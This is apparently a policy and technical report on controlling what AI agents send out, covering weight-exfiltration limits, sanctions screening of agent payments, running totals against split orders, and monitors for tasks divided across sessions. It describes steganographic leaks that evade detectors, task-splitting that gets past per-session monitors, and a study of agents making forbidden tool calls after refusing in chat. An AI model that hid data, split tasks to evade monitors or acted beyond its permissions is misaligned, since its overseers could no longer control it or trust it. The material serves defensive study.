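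That assumption can be less safe for a busy service. A hypothetical service that produces ten million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about 17 bits each, needs 170 megabits a second. A thief using all of that capacity could take the two terabytes in 26 hours, but customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief using 1% of it would need 109 days. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat responses to about a tenth of that size without losing any text. With that compression, the limit could be ten times lower, and a thief using 1% of it would need about three years. The thief could compress the weights too, but weights are generally harder to compress than text.

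They also tested a much tighter limit, in which a strong model could send a weaker one only ten yes-or-no answers. On very hard questions that the strong model could answer and the weaker one had got wrong, the weaker model then answered 7.9% correctly, compared with 6.5% when it answered its own yes-or-no questions. At least on questions like these, such a tight limit would remove most of the benefit of having the stronger model.

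A thief could also hide data in the wording of the model's normal answers. Software can look for this by testing whether the model would have produced those words, but *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some attacks escaped detection for at least 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the invented service's weights would take about 20 months. Leaking a 256-bit secret key would take only about 8,500 tokens, perhaps a dozen long answers.

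The laboratory could set a similar limit for its agent. If its database holds 50 GB and the agent may send 20 MB a day, copying the whole database would take almost seven years. Client A's results would still fit easily within the first day's limit, so protecting them requires a rule that depends on the recipient.

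## Screening the payments an agent makes

The recipient matters even more for a payment than for a file of test results. A chemist can test a reagent, but $4,000 is the same money whether it buys solvent or pays a weapons broker. Sanctions and money-laundering rules therefore depend on who pays and who receives, where the money came from, which banks it passes through and what it is for.

The gateway can read the payee and the amount from the agent's tool call, but it has to infer the purpose from an invoice. The source of the money can be unclear even when every past transaction is visible, because money mixes. Suppose the agent's account holds €900 from ordinary clients and €100 from a client under sanctions, and the agent pays a supplier €100. The strictest method treats the whole payment as tainted. A proportional method treats €10 of it as tainted. A third method assumes that the oldest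 money leaves first, so either all or none of the payment is tainted, depending on who paid first. Under the strictest method, taint spreads as confidentiality labels do, and after enough transactions it would reach nearly everybody's money.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the laboratory is in the United States and its agent receives a $4,000 invoice from Merlin Solvents Limited, a fictitious supplier in Dubai. The agent sends the laboratory's bank a payment instruction giving the payee's name and account number, the amount and the invoice reference.

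Sending that instruction can already have legal consequences. Under OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bank that receives an instruction to wire money to a blocked person, meaning someone whose property American sanctions freeze, should block the funds and report this to OFAC within 10 business days. The laboratory would then generally need a licence to get its money back. A customer who only asks whether a payment would be allowed doesn't face this problem. An agent that tests a doubtful payee by sending a small amount could therefore lose the money, so the gateway should screen the payee before the instruction leaves the laboratory.

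The next step is to check identity. The laboratory's bank verified the laboratory when it opened the account, and the supplier's bank should have done the same for the supplier, but neither bank has checked both parties, so an invoice that combines a real supplier's name with a thief's account number could go undetected. EUbusiness reports that the EU, in drawing up its rules for instant payments, proposed that banks compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match. Banks in the euro area have had to do this since October 2025.

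The bank also compares the payee with sanctions lists. Looking only for identical names would miss different spellings, so the software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two names are. One common method counts edits, meaning the single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer name)

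Suppose the sanctions list includes an unrelated company called Marlin Solvents Limited. The name of the laboratory's supplier, Merlin, differs by one letter in 23 characters and scores 96%. If the sanctioned company sent an invoice as "Marlin Solvents Ltd", that name would be four letters shorter than the listed one and score 83%. With an alarm threshold of 85%, the software would stop the innocent supplier and let the sanctioned company through. Expanding "Ltd" to "Limited" before the comparison would catch the sanctioned company in this case.

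A company's name also doesn't show who owns it. American sanctions cover any company in which blocked persons together own at least half, even if the company is not on any list. The U.S. Treasury describes Iranian intermediaries that manage thousands of overseas shell companies to handle payments for Iran's imports and exports. A gateway that checks only a shell company's name would probably let the payment through.

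Wallet addresses need a different test. An address is a long string of characters that is either on the list or not, so an exact comparison produces almost no false alarms. It can miss many payments to sanctioned parties, though, because they can create new addresses at almost no cost. A near match isn't evidence of a sanctions link, but it can be a sign of fraud. Some thieves create an address with the same first and last characters as a supplier's, hoping the payer will copy the wrong one. To catch this, the gateway should compare the whole address with the one in the supplier register.

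If the payment passes these checks, the travel rule requires the banks to send details with it, including the sender's name, address and account number, so that the receiving bank can do its own screening. The American threshold is $3,000, so the rule covers this payment. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, has withdrawn a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold substantially for cross-border payments and apply the requirements to cryptocurrency. Crypto businesses remain subject to the existing rule, which FinCEN had already interpreted in 2019 as covering them. But the duty falls on financial institutions. If the laboratory and the supplier each control their own wallet directly, there may be no institution to send or receive the details when the agent pays from one to the other.

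The travel rule also identifies the laboratory rather than the agent as the sender, so the receiving bank can't tell from the name whether an employee approved the payment or software made it after reading an email.

The banks then move the money, keep records and report suspicious activity to the authorities. The laboratory should keep the invoice, the screening result and the version of the sanctions list it used, because the banks have only the payment instruction and can't reconstruct why the agent paid.

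### How many alerts are false

JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* quotes EU legislators as writing that the "large majority" of payments flagged by sanctions screening turn out not to involve anyone under sanctions. Payment companies had told EU officials that screening flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments, depending on the company, and that about 99.8% of those alerts were false.

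The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show how many real matches the software missed. If the laboratory's agent made 200 cross-border instant payments a month and the software flagged 5% of them, staff would review ten alerts a month and find a real match about once in four years.

Language models could remove many of the false alarms. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compares eight models with several fuzzy matching methods. Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and used GPT-4o to help write two close variants of each, one that should match and one that shouldn't. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." They also included identical and plainly unrelated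 pairs.

Across a range of realistic thresholds, the four larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method, and the four smaller models raised 80% fewer. Both groups also found 11% more of the true matches. One reason is that the models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. The fuzzy methods gave many true and false matches similar scores, so a bank using them has to choose between stopping innocent payees and missing sanctioned ones.

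If the larger models did as well on the European payments, about one alert in 40 would be real instead of one in 500. That would save staff a great deal of work, though most of the payees they reviewed would still be innocent. The models might not do as well on those payments, because the test had no personal names and used only ten countries whose main languages share the Roman alphabet. OFAC's lists contain many names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, which can be difficult for both methods. Newer models have overtaken all eight in the test.

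Speed is the main drawback. The larger models took an average of 0.45 seconds to compare one pair, while the fuzzy methods compared 400 pairs in about seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per pair, comparing one payee with a list of 10,000 names, one after another, would take 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore used the model only for difficult cases. Their program accepts identical strings as matches, then calculates a fuzzy score for the other pairs. It treats pairs that score below 45 as different and those above 98 as the same, and sends the rest to the model. This nearly halved the running time, to an average of about an eighth of a second per pair with the fastest large model, and was just as accurate. However, they chose the two limits by looking at results from the same data.

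OpenSanctions, a company that compiles sanctions data, describes a further safeguard in *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). One model decides whether two entries refer to the same party, and another checks for reasons that decision might be wrong. If they disagree, a person decides. OpenSanctions is exploring this for merging entries from different watchlists, which is less urgent than clearing a payment. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

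The EU reduced false alarms by making fewer comparisons. Its 2024 law on instant payments has banks check their clients against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening each payment, which is the approach EUbusiness describes in the original proposal. This works because both the payer and the payee have a bank that has checked them. The laboratory can similarly have its gateway screen the whole register of suppliers every day and whenever a list changes, so staff have to clear Merlin only once instead of at every invoice. The laboratory's American bank may still stop some payments, because the EU rule doesn't apply to it.

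### Paying in stablecoins

A bank can often delay an ordinary transfer for an hour to investigate an alert without much harm. Delaying a payment is harder when an agent is using stablecoins to buy something it needs immediately, such as a database search. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) describes x402, a protocol for such payments from the crypto company Coinbase, named after the web's rarely used code 402, "Payment Required".

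The agent requests the data from a website, which returns a price and a wallet address. The agent signs an authorisation and repeats the request. The site, or a company acting for it, submits the authorisation to the blockchain, the shared ledger that records the tokens. The site then sends the data. All this can take a few seconds, and the agent doesn't need an account with the seller.

The authorisation commonly follows the EIP-3009 standard. It contains the payer's wallet, the payee's wallet, the amount, the earliest and latest times when it is valid, and a unique number that prevents anyone from reusing the authorisation. None of these fields records the payment's purpose. An investigator can use the ledger to follow the tokens from wallet to wallet, but a payment for solvent looks the same as a bribe. The laboratory should therefore save each authorisation's unique number with the invoice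 and the agent's original task.

Card payments leave more time between approval and settlement.

| Payment | Approval | When the money moves | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The card's issuer approves it, usually within seconds | Usually a day or more later | The merchant can cancel before settlement, and the cardholder can often dispute the charge later |
| Instant euro transfer | The payer's bank accepts the instruction | Within ten seconds | The payer generally depends on the payee to return the money |
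| Stablecoin through x402 | The payer's wallet signs | Typically within seconds | The payee can return the tokens, or the issuer may be able to freeze them |

The delay before a card payment settles is useful only if somebody checks the payment again in that time. It helps most with ordinary mistakes, such as an agent ordering the same reagent twice. For sanctions, it matters more that a card payment involves several institutions with screening duties, whereas an x402 payment may involve only two wallets and some software.

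The laboratory can't count on stopping a payment once the agent has signed the authorisation and sent it to the seller. The gateway should therefore keep the signing key and sign only after the checks pass, because an agent that holds the key can pay without the gateway. The laboratory can also keep very little money in the wallet, which makes sense for purchases of a few cents, where a staff member's review would cost far more than the data.

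### Building the checks into the payment

See and Tan propose running the compliance checks on the blockchain. They work at Singapore's monetary authority and its infocomm regulator but write in a personal capacity. In their system, a compliance agent mediates between a buyer agent and a seller agent. The buyer agent signs an authorisation, as in x402. The compliance agent submits it to a program called a policy wrapper, which applies the relevant rules before any money moves. Each check returns pass, fail or pending.

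In one of two demonstrated scenarios, the payment passes a sanctions check and a check on the source of the buyer's funds. The system settles it immediately and records the check results alongside the transaction.

In the other, the amount is above the level at which the buyer must show where the money came from. The check returns "pending" and nothing settles. The compliance agent suggests splitting the payment in two. The part that already meets the conditions goes to the seller, and the rest goes into escrow, here a program that holds the money until a condition is met. The buyer submits a statement about the source of the funds, the system records it under the buyer's identity, and the compliance agent releases the rest.

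The design sensibly lets the language models negotiate a way to satisfy the rules but uses ordinary code to determine whether a payment satisfies them. Escrow also gives the seller some assurance that the money exists while the buyer collects evidence.

But the result is only as reliable as the facts behind it. The sanctions check depends on someone keeping the list up to date and linking wallets to their owners, and a statement about the source of funds can be false. The buyer agent must also have no other way to pay, such as a key that can sign an ordinary transfer of the same stablecoin and so bypass the policy wrapper. Splitting a payment is a familiar way to stay under a threshold, though here the system holds the second part until the evidence arrives.

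This is a demonstration, and See and Tan report no error rates, costs or settlement times. Neither scenario involves a near match with a sanctioned name. The "pending" result would suit such a case, but a seller might not want the payment held in escrow until a false alarm clears.

### Identifying agents and what they may spend

Ant, Mastercard and Visa are now working on ways to "know your agent", much as banks have long had to "know your customer". *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that on 6 September the three companies announced a collaboration aimed at letting card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise trusted agents from one another's systems. They will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. Zhuoqun Bian, who runs Ant's business technology arm, summarised the problem as "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who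 authorized it?"

Who owns an agent matters most for sanctions, because the law applies to the people and companies behind the agent. A shared scheme for recognising agents could save every seller from investigating each new one. Its operator could also withdraw recognition from a compromised agent at all participating companies at once, if they agree to honour the withdrawal.

A spending mandate, which is a signed statement of what an agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when, would help answer the question of authority. The laboratory's mandate might allow the agent to pay registered suppliers against an invoice, up to €5,000 a week until the end of the year. Like any permission token, it has to contain all of those limits, including the restriction to registered suppliers.

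The payment company can verify the mandate's signature, expiry date and amount, and it can check the payee if the mandate lists accounts or wallets. It usually can't tell whether the invoice is genuine or whether the solvent arrived, but the laboratory can check both against its own records. Purpose is the hardest term of the mandate to enforce because a seller can describe almost anything as laboratory supplies.

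Gordon also cites an April note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that identifies a mismatch between agents and payment systems. An agent may respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions, while a payment system has to follow predictable rules. A mandate can reduce this problem by setting fixed limits on the agent's choices, but it doesn't improve the choices the agent makes within those limits.

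### Risk hidden in the route

International payments often pass through banks that neither the payer nor the payee chose. A foreign bank can make dollar payments through a correspondent account, which is an account at an American bank. If it loses that account, its customers may be unable to receive dollars, even if none of them is under sanctions.

In a notice on 5 October 2026, OFAC warned foreign financial institutions that they risk sanctions under a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast if they still do business with Iran or its financial sector. If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank knowingly took part in certain sanctioned activities, it can prohibit the bank's American correspondent accounts or impose strict conditions on them. It publishes the conditions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and adds any bank it bars to the public CAPTA list.

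OFAC addressed the notice to banks, but PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) explains why it matters to other companies. A payment to a legitimate supplier can fail because of a bank several steps away. Even if the payment is legal, the payer may find that no bank will process it.

Banque Misr UAE is an example of a bank that could cause this. The U.S. Treasury estimates that the bank processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that may belong to Iranian shadow banking networks. According to Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), the proposed response would bar American financial institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for the bank and require them to take reasonable steps to keep its transactions out of the accounts they hold for other foreign banks. The measure would affect an innocent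 solvent supplier that banked there as well as the front companies.

The laboratory's gateway can compare a supplier's bank with the CAPTA list, which would catch the simplest cases. It usually can't identify the intermediary banks, so the laboratory has to ask its own bank about them. Even checking every bank on the route before payment might miss one that the Treasury bars the following day.

A failed route also creates an opening for fraud. If Merlin's bank loses its American account, Merlin will write to the laboratory with new bank details, which is also what a thief posing as Merlin would do. The agent shouldn't accept the change based only on an email. A member of staff can call the supplier on a number already in the register, and the gateway can then screen the new bank before releasing the payment.

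Stablecoins avoid the correspondent banks, but the supplier still needs to exchange the tokens for ordinary money, and the exchange it uses may be under sanctions. ABA Banking Journal reports that OFAC sanctioned two digital asset exchanges that it said the Iranian regime used to launder funds and evade sanctions. A gateway that screens only the supplier's name would miss a payment to a wallet at one of those exchanges.

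### The issuer's duties

The company that issues a stablecoin may be able to act after a payment has settled, as Tether did when it froze the tokens linked to Iran's central bank. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), which the Treasury proposed in April 2026 to implement the GENIUS Act, would require American issuers to have the technical means to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions. Issuers would also have to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, and run an effective sanctions compliance programme. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) notes that the duties would extend beyond the first sale of a token to later transactions between other holders.

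Issuers would know very little about most of those holders. FinCEN and OFAC explain that many issuers deal directly with only a few large companies, such as exchanges, which supply everyone else. In June, FinCEN and the federal banking and credit union agencies separately proposed requiring issuers to identify only the customers they serve directly. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty as unfeasible. An issuer might therefore be able to freeze the solvent supplier's tokens without knowing who the supplier is.

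Exchanges are better placed to identify ordinary users. In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges, according to *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026). The proposal raises new questions about stablecoins from foreign issuers, and it would do little about a payment between two wallets that no exchange controls.

*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the main federal bank regulator published its own rule in October, to take effect with the act on 18 January 2027. That rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption, but leaves sanctions and money laundering to a separate rulemaking. Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* notes that the duties in the April proposal would begin 12 months after the final version is published. That version had not been published by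 late October 2026, so unless the Treasury shortens the delay, the detailed duties can't begin before late October 2027, more than nine months after the act takes effect.

Even an issuer that can freeze tokens may act too late to protect the laboratory. A freeze can keep the money from a sanctioned supplier that hasn't yet exchanged the tokens, but the agent has still made the payment, and OFAC can hold the laboratory strictly liable for it.

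## Payloads split into permitted parts

A gateway that checks each transfer separately can approve every part of something it would block as a whole. A buyer who wants 20 litres of a restricted chemical can place ten orders of two litres each, and each order may be acceptable by itself. Better recognition doesn't solve this, because the gateway has already identified every part correctly.

### Structuring cash

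Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. In the United States, they must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 for one person in one business day. Someone who wants to avoid a report on $27,000 could deposit $9,000 on each of three days. This crime is called structuring. According to FinCEN (2025), it covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

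The government can also lower the threshold, as it has near the Mexican border. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Joins the Government-Wide Pursuit of Cartels* (2025) describes an order that made money services businesses there report cash transactions of $200 or more. The current order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets the threshold at $1,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico.

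A $1,000 threshold would catch the three deposits of $9,000, but also produce a report on every ordinary customer who deposits $1,000. Anyone could still avoid it by making 30 deposits of $900. FinCEN seems to expect this, since its order encourages businesses to report customers who evade the new threshold. Low thresholds also create a lot of paperwork, and PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may raise the national ones. The recently withdrawn plan for cross-border payments would have required records from $250 instead of $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

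The ban on structuring has no minimum amount, so people can't avoid it by making smaller deposits. It doesn't affect a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 a day if that is what the shop takes in. FinCEN confirms that deposits near $10,000 don't, by themselves, require a bank to file a suspicious activity report.

Purpose is hard to establish. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), from the inspector general for the US tax authority, reviewed the tax authority's structuring investigations. In 91% of the 278 sampled cases where auditors could determine the source of the money, it was legal. Investigators had generally seized money because of the pattern of deposits, before asking the owners about it. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, and the auditors mostly found no evidence that anyone had looked into them. Structuring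 legal money is still an offence, so these cases weren't necessarily mistakes, but the tax authority had decided in 2014 to stop pursuing such cases except in unusual circumstances.

The laboratory's gateway can't detect why an order was split either, and an agent may split one without meaning to evade anything. If the gateway holds an order for 12 litres, the agent may try two orders for six, just as it would try another supplier if the first had run out. The laboratory therefore needs a rule that makes splitting pointless, whatever the reason.

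### Running totals

A running-total rule adds up how much of one type of thing a party has bought or sent over a period, and holds the transfer that would take the total past a limit. For each new order, the gateway calculates:

total = this order + all orders it has allowed for the same party and type within the period

Suppose the laboratory may buy ten litres of a listed solvent in any 30 days.

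| Date | Order | Already allowed in the period | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 4 litres | 0 | 4 | Allow |
| 9 March | 3 litres | 4 | 7 | Allow |
| 20 March | 2 litres | 7 | 9 | Allow |
| 27 March | 2.5 litres | 9 | 11.5 | Hold |
| 2 April | 2.5 litres | 5 | 7.5 | Allow |

Staff reject the order on 27 March, so it doesn't count towards later totals. By 2 April the first order is more than 30 days old and no longer counts either. The held order is no more suspicious than the others, so whoever reviews it needs to see all four March orders.

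A limit for each calendar month would be weaker, because the agent could buy ten litres on 31 March and ten more on 1 April. Even the 30-day rule lets a buyer accumulate about 120 litres a year, so the laboratory might add a yearly limit of 40 litres. The gateway also has to track the amount of the substance, not the number of bottles. It has to check the total and record the new order in a single step. Otherwise, when the total is nine litres, two agents could each request one litre at the same moment and both get approval, which would bring the total to 11.

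### When nobody has the whole record

Suppose three of the laboratory's agents each buy eight litres from a different supplier in the same month. Together they buy 24 litres, but each agent's log and each supplier's books show only eight. If all three agents use one gateway with a shared record, the gateway holds the second order. It would still miss a bottle that a scientist bought with a credit card, or an order that another company's agent placed for the laboratory.

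Banks have rules for combining their own records. eCFR's *Aggregation* counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows the same person made both deposits, it must report $11,000. But if the second deposit goes to another bank, neither bank has a total over $10,000 to report.

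DNA suppliers have the same weakness, and Chan and colleagues report that split orders can get around the checks that each supplier makes alone.

### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

Running totals work for litres, euros and the number of people whose data the laboratory sends abroad, but less well for facts, which have no common unit.

Suppose the laboratory lets its agents share average results as long as each average covers at least five clients. One agent tells a partner that the average arsenic level in ten clients' wells is 12 micrograms per litre. Another agent later gives the average for the same clients without client B, which is 8. Each message follows the rule, but the partner can now work out client B's result:

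(10 × 12) − (9 × 8) = 48 micrograms per litre

The gateway could prevent this by recording which averages each recipient has received and blocking any new one that covers nearly the same clients as an earlier one. It could also add a small random error to each average. If each average could be wrong by up to 1 microgram, the partner's figure for client B could be wrong by up to 19 micrograms, while the averages would still be useful. The gateway would have to give the same altered average in response to repeated requests, because a partner who received many different versions could average out the errors.

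Neither method accounts for what the partner knows from other sources. If client B has told the partner its result, the partner could work out another client's result from an average of the two. The five-client rule blocks that average, but it doesn't help if the partner already knows four of the five results.

### Tasks divided among models

People can also split a harmful task across different conversations, accounts or models. Single steps are often ambiguous. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) notes that copying images may be part of a backup or a theft, and finds that language models detect misuse less reliably in agents' actions than in ordinary harmful prompts.

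*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, August 2026) compares three ways to detect such divided tasks, using 336 scenarios. One detector checks each session separately. Another picks out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and checks them together. The third, also called Magnet, uses a checklist of the components that each kind of attack needs. It records which components a user has obtained in any session and flags the user once the collection is complete enough. Unlike an ordinary running total, it counts only different kinds of component, so obtaining the same one twice adds nothing.

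| Detector | Attacks found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's checklist | 75.0% | About 95% |

The last figure is calculated from Magnet's published combined score. All three would be much lower in real use, because the researchers balanced the test between attacks and harmless cases. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about one flag in 50 would be correct at Magnet's error rates. The real figure might be somewhat better, since some of the harmless cases in the test were failed attacks, which are probably harder to distinguish from successful attacks than ordinary conversations are.

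Magnet also depends on experts having listed an attack's components in advance, and the test covered only two kinds of attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that nobody can know every harmful aim beforehand. Its scoring gives monitors no credit for flagging too early. This is sensible, because a monitor could otherwise score well by stopping the first harmless-looking part, which in practice would also stop many innocent users.

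Magnet adds up activity by user account, so it fails if someone uses several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works across accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups requests with similar content, whoever sent them. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together.

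The researchers tested the new monitor on hacking exercises hidden in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it detected 65.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best monitor that judged each conversation separately detected 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When the researchers adjusted both monitors to detect 85% of attacks, the new one stopped 4.3% of harmless conversations and the other stopped 9.0%.

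This is a real improvement, but it would still stop many innocent users. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means stopping about 400 harmless ones. The advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows. And a company can compare only its own accounts, so it may miss a task that someone splits among several companies' models.

### One identity for all of a deployer's agents

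The laboratory could give all its agents a shared identity to present to every supplier. Each supplier could then add up the laboratory's purchases, however many agents or accounts placed the orders.

Someone has to decide which businesses count as one buyer. FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank can treat them as one if, for example, they share employees and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. Suppliers could apply a similar test to companies that run agents.

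A shared identity also means a shared limit. A university with 200 laboratories might use up a ten-litre limit in a morning. It could give each laboratory its own limit, but then a buyer could split orders among laboratories, so the university would also need an overall limit. A determined buyer can also register a new company. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods and devices. They also suggest using internet addresses, but two unrelated start-ups in one building may share an internet address and get each other's orders held.

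### Pooling suppliers' records

Even with a shared identity, a supplier can't see what its competitors have sold. Suppliers could report sales of listed items to a common register that adds them up. Chan and colleagues think sharing records this way could help DNA suppliers notice split orders, and the U.S. Senate bill S. 3741 would require suppliers to have a privacy-preserving way to do it.

The main privacy objection is that a register of purchases could reveal a company's research plans to a thief or a competitor. The register's operator can reduce this risk by recording only listed items, replacing customers' names with codes and deleting entries once they are too old to count.

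SecureDNA can use cryptography to compare a customer's sequence with a database of hazardous ones without revealing either. A register also needs to add up orders, and cryptography lets it do so without seeing any supplier's figure. Suppose two independent organisations run the register, and three suppliers have each sold eight litres to the same laboratory. Each supplier splits its figure into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each organisation.

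| Supplier | Number sent to organisation 1 | Number sent to organisation 2 | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 53 | −45 | 8 |
| Y | −20 | 28 | 8 |
| Z | 11 | −3 | 8 |
| Total | 44 | −20 | 24 |

The organisations exchange only their totals, which add up to 24. Neither learns what any one supplier sold unless they break the rules and compare the individual numbers. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

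If there are only two suppliers, either can still work out the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. The register should therefore show suppliers only whether a new order would exceed the limit. A supplier could still find the total by asking about invented orders of different sizes, so the register should require the buyer's signature on each one. These measures don't detect a supplier that reports false figures. When a total does exceed the limit, a reviewer has to see the actual orders.

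Pooling records can also weaken competition, because suppliers who know one another's customers and sales can more easily divide up the market or keep prices high. If they all rely on one register, an error could leave a customer with nowhere to buy. But the register doesn't need prices, and an independent body can run it. Each supplier can make its own decision about a held order, and customers can have a right to correct mistakes. These safeguards seem good enough for a short list of dangerous items. They would be much less convincing for a register of everything laboratories buy, which would reveal most of their research and could be expensive for small suppliers to maintain.

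### Unusual combinations of purchases

Some dangerous projects need modest amounts of several things, so no single total looks high. Roehner and colleagues want suppliers to look for unusual combinations, which could reveal such a project. Finding them requires much broader records than a running total, because the individual items may be ordinary.

It would also raise many false alarms, because so few customers are dangerous. A contract laboratory would probably be wrongly flagged more often than most, since its purchases can change with each new client. A supplier could reasonably ask what the flagged purchases are for, but refusing the order because of the pattern alone would repeat the tax authority's mistake. The laboratory's agent can attach a project number to each order so that staff can answer the supplier's question quickly.

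## Where the check sits and what happens to held payloads

A payload check can sit in four main places: the model itself, the gateway between the model and its tools, the protocol that carries the transfer, and the bank or supplier that receives it. The same payload can be checked more than once, as when a laboratory's gateway checks an order and the supplier then asks what it is for. Different facts are available in each place, and different people can switch the check off.

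| Place | Facts available | Who can switch it off | Payloads it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | The task, the conversation and every document the agent has read, but no proof of anyone's identity | In effect, anyone whose text the model reads | Cases that no written rule covers |
| Gateway | The tool call, the deployer's records and running totals, and the purpose as the agent states it | The deployer's administrators, and sometimes the user | Data, code and spending |
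| Transfer protocol | The standard fields of the message, such as payer, payee, amount and mandate | Nobody during a transfer, though the parties may be able to use another protocol | Payments, and other transfers that a few fixed fields can describe |
| Receiving bank or supplier | The product, the customer's verified identity and its past dealings with that company | The bank or supplier, within the law | Chemicals, DNA and money |

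Confidential data has to be checked before the agent sends it. If the agent emails client A's results to the wrong company, that company has them before its software can examine them. A supplier can check a reagent order after receiving it, because it hasn't shipped the bottle yet.

A gateway's reliability depends on who may turn it off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its programming agent started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The people who switch off a check are often the ones waiting for the work, so the laboratory should put someone else in control of the gateway's rules.

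Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP leaves consent and access control to the software that uses it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) quotes the specification's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The US National Security Agency's 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, lists gaps that developers need to close before using MCP where security is critical. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the 28 July 2026 revision moves still more of the responsibility to developers and platform operators.

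In AP2, an open protocol for payments by agents, a signed checkout mandate fixes what the agent is buying. According to AP2's documentation, a linked payment mandate shows the card network and the issuing bank that an agent is involved and whether a person was present. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, points out that existing payment systems are designed for a person at the checkout and offer limited support for delegating authority to software. The mandates fill part of that gap, but only for payments made through AP2.

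### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The model has access to facts that the other checks lack, such as the scientist's original request and the email that changed the agent's plan. A deployer might therefore hope a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation will also refuse to carry them out.

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, health care, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools such as one for wiring money, and chat with tools and added pressure. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden, for example because it lacked an approval ticket. The table shows how often a model with tools but no added pressure made an unsafe call after refusing the matching request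 in plain chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | The same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, so it seems to have had a general tendency not to use them.

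The researchers also looked inside the models for a cause and found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. But restoring it to its level in plain chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, compared with 90% in Gemma. Mostly the model stopped calling tools, and the calls it still made were as bad as before. Developers therefore can't yet fix the problem by turning up this signal.

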